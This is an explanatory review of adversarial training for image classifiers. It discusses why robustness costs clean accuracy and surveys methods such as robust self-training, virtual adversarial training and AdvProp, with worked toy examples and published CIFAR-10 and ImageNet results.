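Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a dataset on which the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1. The coordinate x₁ equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d further coordinates is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one of these barely predicts the label, but the sign of their average is correct more than 99% of the time. An L∞ perturbation of size 2η = 0.06 can shift all their means from ηy to −ηy but hardly changes x₁.

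They prove that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p) = 19δ

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. If an attacker reverses the means of the other coordinates in an input of class +1 with x₁ = +1, the result looks exactly like a clean input of class −1 whose x₁ is wrong. A classifier that answers "+1" to get the attacked input right will therefore get the clean one wrong. Inputs with a correct x₁ are 19 times as common as inputs with a wrong one, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. Using x₁ alone gives 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

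This argument doesn't depend on the number of training examples. The 87.8% in the running example is the accuracy that adversarial training reaches with unlimited data.

Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set in experiments on real images. With few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. As they added examples, the advantage shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. Adding clean images to every batch didn't prevent this drop.

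In the running example, adversarial training acts as if every coordinate had extra variance, which suggests why it helps when data are scarce. In a small sample, some directions vary less by chance than they do in the full distribution, and the ordinary classifier gives them too much weight. The added variance limits this error, and statisticians often add it deliberately. With more data, the estimates improve and the added variance is less useful, but suppressing x₂ still reduces accuracy on clean data.

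### Too few examples

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that people are both accurate and robust when perturbations are too faint to see. They argue that an accurate and robust classifier therefore exists, and that a flexible network with unlimited data should find it. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore.

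Raghunathan and colleagues show that harm can arise without any such conflict by analysing linear regression without noise. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Many weight vectors fit this example, and the shortest is (0, 0, 1). Adding the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, also 1, changes the shortest fit to (½, ½, 1). This halves the error in the first weight but moves the second away from its correct value of 0. If clean inputs have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 10 along the second, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

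A third example, (0, 1, 0) with target 0, determines all the weights and brings the error to zero. So correctly labelled extra data can increase the error when examples are scarce, but this stops once the examples cover every direction.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the number of labelled images grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training began to harm clean accuracy as the amount of data grew. The two trends could be different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite an analysis by Min and colleagues in which the gap first widens and then closes if the attack is weak, but persists even with unlimited data if the attack is strong enough to change the correct answer. The trend over CIFAR-10's 50,000 images can't show whether the gap would close completely with more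 data.

### Why robustness needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) restates a Gaussian example by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues that illustrates the need for data. Suppose the class means are ±θ in 10,000 dimensions, where every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5. A classifier can take its weights from a single labelled example, w = y · x. On a new input x′ of class +1, the score w · x′ averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%.

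But the classifier's weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4, while the true entries have size 1. An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.5 uses every weight to lower the score by a total of about 20,000, which makes nearly every answer wrong. Averaging 100 labelled examples removes most of the noise. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,000, and the classifier's answers are still almost always right. In general, the number of labelled examples needed for robustness grows at least as fast as √d/log d, while one example is enough for clean accuracy.

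The missing information is more about the inputs than the labels. Zhai and colleagues prove that one labelled example is enough for robustness too, if the learner also has a number of unlabelled examples proportional to d. The unlabelled inputs vary most along the line between the class means, which reveals the line's direction, and the labelled example shows which end is class +1.

Robust self-training applies a similar idea to photographs. An ordinary network trained on the labelled images assigns labels to a large unlabelled set, and a new network then trains adversarially on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues used CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and an L∞ budget of 8/255.

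| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The last row should be compared with the ordinary network that had the same extra images. By that comparison, the loss of clean accuracy shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training removes the loss in noiseless linear regression, but 500,000 images didn't remove it here. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found a milder shortage of data on FONTS, a synthetic dataset of printed letters, where adversarial training matched the accuracy of ordinary training when it had roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

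The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%.

### Perturbing against the model's own prediction

Zhai and colleagues also show that robust error is at most the clean error plus the share of inputs on which an attack can change the model's answer. Measuring that share takes no labels. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had already used label-free perturbations to improve accuracy on clean data. The fuller account by Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, adds this term to the ordinary loss for every input x, labelled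 or not:

max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of D[ p(y | x, θ̂), p(y | x + r, θ) ]

Here p is the model's list of class probabilities, D measures how far apart two such lists are, and θ̂ is a copy of the current weights that stays fixed during the update. The model's own prediction at x replaces the correct label, so Miyato and colleagues call the label virtual.

The attack can't use FGSM because the gradient of D is zero at r = 0, where the two predictions are identical and D is at its minimum. For small r, D is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The best r therefore points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, as the survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) explains. To find it, the algorithm starts from a tiny random vector, computes the gradient of D there, which is close to H times that vector, and rescales the result to length ε. Repeating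 this turns the vector towards the eigenvector. The whole method takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the added term is approximately

½ ε² · p(1 − p) · ‖w‖²

where p is the probability of class +1. The term is largest for inputs near the boundary, where p is close to ½. Reducing it over unlabelled data pushes the boundary into regions with few inputs. That helps if the classes form separate clusters, because the boundary then belongs in the gap between them. If a gap runs through the middle of a class, it can do harm.

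Miyato and colleagues reported the best results of the time for semi-supervised learning, where only some images have labels, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. But when all of CIFAR-10's labels were available, a later method derived from theirs used 500,000 additional unlabelled images only to keep predictions stable under attack, which doesn't by itself teach the network which predictions are correct. It reached 83.2% clean accuracy, compared with 91.8% for robust self-training with the same unlabelled images.

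Recent adversarial training methods often include a term of this kind, but to improve robustness. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, varied the term's weight in their own method on CIFAR-10. Without the term, the network's accuracy was 86.54% on clean data and 54.23% under PGD. At the largest weight they tried, clean accuracy fell to 82.85% and accuracy under PGD rose to 56.89%.

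### Separate statistics for perturbed images

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) attributes the harm to clean accuracy to the difference between the distributions of clean and perturbed images. Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized image network, only on perturbed ImageNet photographs. Its clean accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. Training on perturbed images first and clean ones afterwards recovered 3.3 points. The same schedule raised the clean accuracy of the larger EfficientNet-B7 to 84.8%, 0.3 points higher than ordinary training.

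Their method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds of image at once but changes the batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts the mean of each unit's activity over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a unit averages 0 on clean images and 2 on perturbed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A mixed batch has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the clean images come out with an average of −0.71 instead of 0. AdvProp avoids the distortion by giving perturbed images their own normalisation layers. For each batch, the algorithm

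- runs the attack through the auxiliary normalisation layers,
- computes the loss on the clean images with the main layers and on the perturbed images with the auxiliary ones,
- adds the two losses and updates the weights, which are otherwise shared.

At test time it discards the auxiliary layers, so the final network is no larger.

EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.2% accuracy on ImageNet with AdvProp and 84.5% with ordinary training. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 for larger ones. These are the best results from several attack strengths, up to 4/255, so picking the best may explain part of the smallest gains. The gain was much larger on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusual, difficult, unaltered photographs, where B7's accuracy rose by 7 points to 44.7%.

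This is good evidence that a network with enough capacity can learn something useful from perturbed images. It doesn't show that the network becomes robust, since Xie and colleagues tuned the method for clean accuracy and kept the normalisation layers that had never processed a perturbed image.

The extra computation AdvProp requires has limited its use. A five-step attack adds five gradient computations to each batch, and the second loss adds another. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that the original method's accuracy falls severely when it is limited to the computation used in ordinary training, and proposes a variant that needs less. AdvProp also depends on batch normalisation, but vision transformers usually normalise each image separately, so they don't mix the statistics of clean and perturbed images.

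### Language models and new tasks

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so researchers who use adversarial training on language models perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any word, so the perturbation serves mainly to smooth the model, as in virtual adversarial training, rather than to defend it against altered text.

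Chen Zhu and colleagues published one such method, FreeLB, in 2019. Using it during fine-tuning raised BERT-base's score on a standard collection of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4, and the score of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, so these gains are weak evidence of how much the method would help current models.

Clean accuracy on the training task can also be a poor predictor of performance on other tasks. Hadi Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarially trained ImageNet networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on ImageNet but often did better after further training on other image datasets. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that robust features remain useful under several training objectives.

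### Label leaking

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM did better on attacked images than on clean ones, because it could predict the label from the perturbation. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio had described the same anomaly on ImageNet in 2016 and named it label leaking.

The running example with the extra coordinate x₃, which is zero on all clean inputs, shows how this can happen. Suppose training has produced the score

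f(x) = x₁ + 20x₂ + x₃ − 1000x₃³

On clean inputs the last two terms vanish, and accuracy is the usual 98.7%. Now apply FGSM with an L∞ budget of 0.3 to an input of class +1:

1. The gradient at the clean input is (1, 20, 1), so the attack lowers every coordinate by 0.3.
2. The changes to x₁ and x₂ lower the score by 6.3, which would usually be enough to reverse the answer.
3. At x₃ = −0.3, however, the last two terms add 26.7.

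The average score rises from 5 to 25.4. For class −1, all the signs reverse, so x₃ moves to +0.3 and the score falls far below zero. The sign of x₃ now reveals the label, and accuracy on attacked inputs is nearly 100%.

Kurakin and colleagues recommended computing the attack without the correct label, such as by using the class the model currently predicts. In the example, x₃ then contains information only about the model's existing prediction, and accuracy on attacked inputs falls back to 98.7%. Virtual adversarial training also avoids the leak because it computes perturbations without the correct label.

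### Catastrophic overfitting

Removing the label doesn't make the example's classifier robust. The most damaging perturbation for class +1 lowers x₁ and x₂ but raises x₃ to +0.3, which brings the average score down to −28. Robust accuracy is therefore close to zero. FGSM misses this perturbation because the slope at x₃ = 0 points the other way. PGD from a random starting point finds it almost half the time, so a few restarts are enough to find it.

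During one-step adversarial training with FGSM, accuracy under PGD can collapse to almost zero within an epoch while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget, so FGSM finds something close to the worst perturbation. But training lowers the loss only at the points FGSM finds, and the network can achieve this by making the loss nonlinear between the clean image and those points. The nonlinearity weakens FGSM, which lowers the training loss, so further training reinforces it.

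A collapse in robustness can look like an improvement if only clean accuracy is measured. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network was three points more accurate on clean images than their PGD-trained one, but it failed completely under PGD. Similarly, the classifier in the example keeps its full weight on x₂ and its 98.7% clean accuracy because the one-step attack no longer penalises it for relying on x₂.

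Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed in 2020 that a random starting point often prevents the collapse. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, training with one FGSM step of length 10/255 from a random start gave about 46% accuracy under PGD, as good as seven-step training. With a step of 16/255, accuracy under PGD was zero again. They also recommended testing the network with PGD during training and stopping training when this accuracy drops.

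In the example, a random start exposes the trick unless x₃ starts within about 0.018 of zero, which happens 6% of the time. Anywhere else, the slope has the opposite sign, so the attack moves x₃ in the damaging direction. In 2020, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion proposed reducing the bend by penalising differences in direction between the gradients at the clean image and at a random point nearby.

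### Unlimited attacks on Gaussian data

A stronger attack during training would be expected to cost more clean accuracy, until nothing is left to learn. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, describes an exception. Each coordinate of the input is Gaussian with mean yμ, where μ is positive, so a classifier with positive weights answers correctly. The loss is −y w · x, and the attack has an L∞ budget of ε. An average training step with learning rate η changes each weight by

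η(μ − ε · sign(w))

If ε is larger than μ and the weight is positive, the attack reverses the class means, so the training data look mislabelled and the weight falls by η(ε − μ) per step. Once the weight becomes negative, the attack reverses direction and the weight rises by η(ε + μ) per step. The upward steps are larger, so the weight spends less time below zero than above it. With μ = 1, ε = 1.5 and η = ½, it rises by 1.25 or falls by 0.25 at each step, and is positive at five steps out of six.

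More generally, a weight is positive for a fraction ½ + μ/(2ε) of the time, and its average is ημ at any budget. In many dimensions these small positive averages add up. Hayes trained classifiers on 100 coordinates with μ = 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifiers reached perfect clean accuracy at budgets of up to four times the mean. At ten times the mean, accuracy was mostly between 80% and 90%, although with one of the three losses it fluctuated between 0% and 100%. If the weights fluctuate independently, the formula predicts 99.8% at four times the mean and 89% at ten times.

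The classifier isn't robust at these budgets, and Hayes doesn't claim that it is. The worst-case loss is smallest when every weight is zero, but then the classifier gives no answer. Gradient descent keeps overshooting that point, and the overshoot happens to favour the correct sign.

Hayes then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD. At perturbation budgets of 127/255 and 255/255, its clean accuracy never rose above 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. With a budget of 127/255, the attacker can turn every photograph almost uniformly grey, and a deep network with ten classes has no single sign that could restore its accuracy. Hayes concludes that results about linear classifiers on Gaussian data may not carry over to realistic problems. The same caution applies to the two-dimensional example, which can show that a mechanism is possible but not how much it matters in photographs.

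### Reducing the loss of clean accuracy

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. They studied training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after a perturbation of less than a tenth of the budget. Weakening the attack on these images hardly changed the robustness of a ResNet-18, and a suitable attack strength raised its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images reduced robustness considerably.

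Their full method combines weaker attacks on such images with a term that makes predictions vary smoothly between differently altered copies of an image. Compared with PGD training on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. Both gains are small, and clean accuracy remains well below the roughly 95% that an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches.

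Other methods use an ordinary network as a guide. Zhou and Pei suggest that adversarial training fails to learn some useful features. Suppose each class has two features, and 60% of its images show both, 20% only the first and 20% only the second. If a network has learned the first feature, learning the second lets it recognise the images that lack the first, but also gives an attacker another feature to target.

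With the values Zhou and Pei choose, learning the second feature raises the probability of the correct class under attack from 0 to 0.20 on images that show only that feature, but lowers it from 0.52 to 0.21 on images that show both. (These figures correct a small error in their calculation that doesn't affect the conclusion.) Images with both features are three times as common, so learning the second feature lowers the average probability across the two groups, and training doesn't favor it. More data in the same proportions wouldn't change this, but starting from an ordinary network, which has already learned both features, might.

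Their method therefore copies the weights of an ordinary network and trains the copy on attacked images. The training target is the ordinary network's prediction for the clean image, softened to make the probabilities less extreme, instead of the correct label. They also tested five earlier methods on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network as the teacher, to see when such a teacher helps. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD.

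| Method | WideResNet-34-10 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no teacher | 86.84% / 56.83% | 83.92% / 51.71% |
| ARD | 88.84% / 58.22% | 80.11% / 48.60% |
| IAD | 87.65% / 60.65% | 79.82% / 49.71% |
| RSLAD | 87.91% / 60.46% | 86.93% / 46.00% |
| LTD | 84.42% / 58.80% | 80.85% / 50.80% |
| LBGAT | 88.70% / 59.64% | 77.85% / 45.80% |

Zhou and Pei conclude that an ordinary teacher improves both measures in the large network and lowers both in the small one, which lacks the capacity to imitate the teacher. Most results in the table fit this conclusion, but LTD lowered clean accuracy in the large network and RSLAD raised it in the small one.

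On the small network, their method reached 83.45% clean accuracy and 51.87% under AutoAttack. Starting from random weights instead of weights copied from the ordinary network reduced clean accuracy by about one point, so the copied weights explain only a small part of the result. In their experiments, PGD training scored 43.77% under AutoAttack, about eight points below their method. Wang and colleagues measured 46.74% for PGD training with the same architecture, which would make the gain in robustness about five points.
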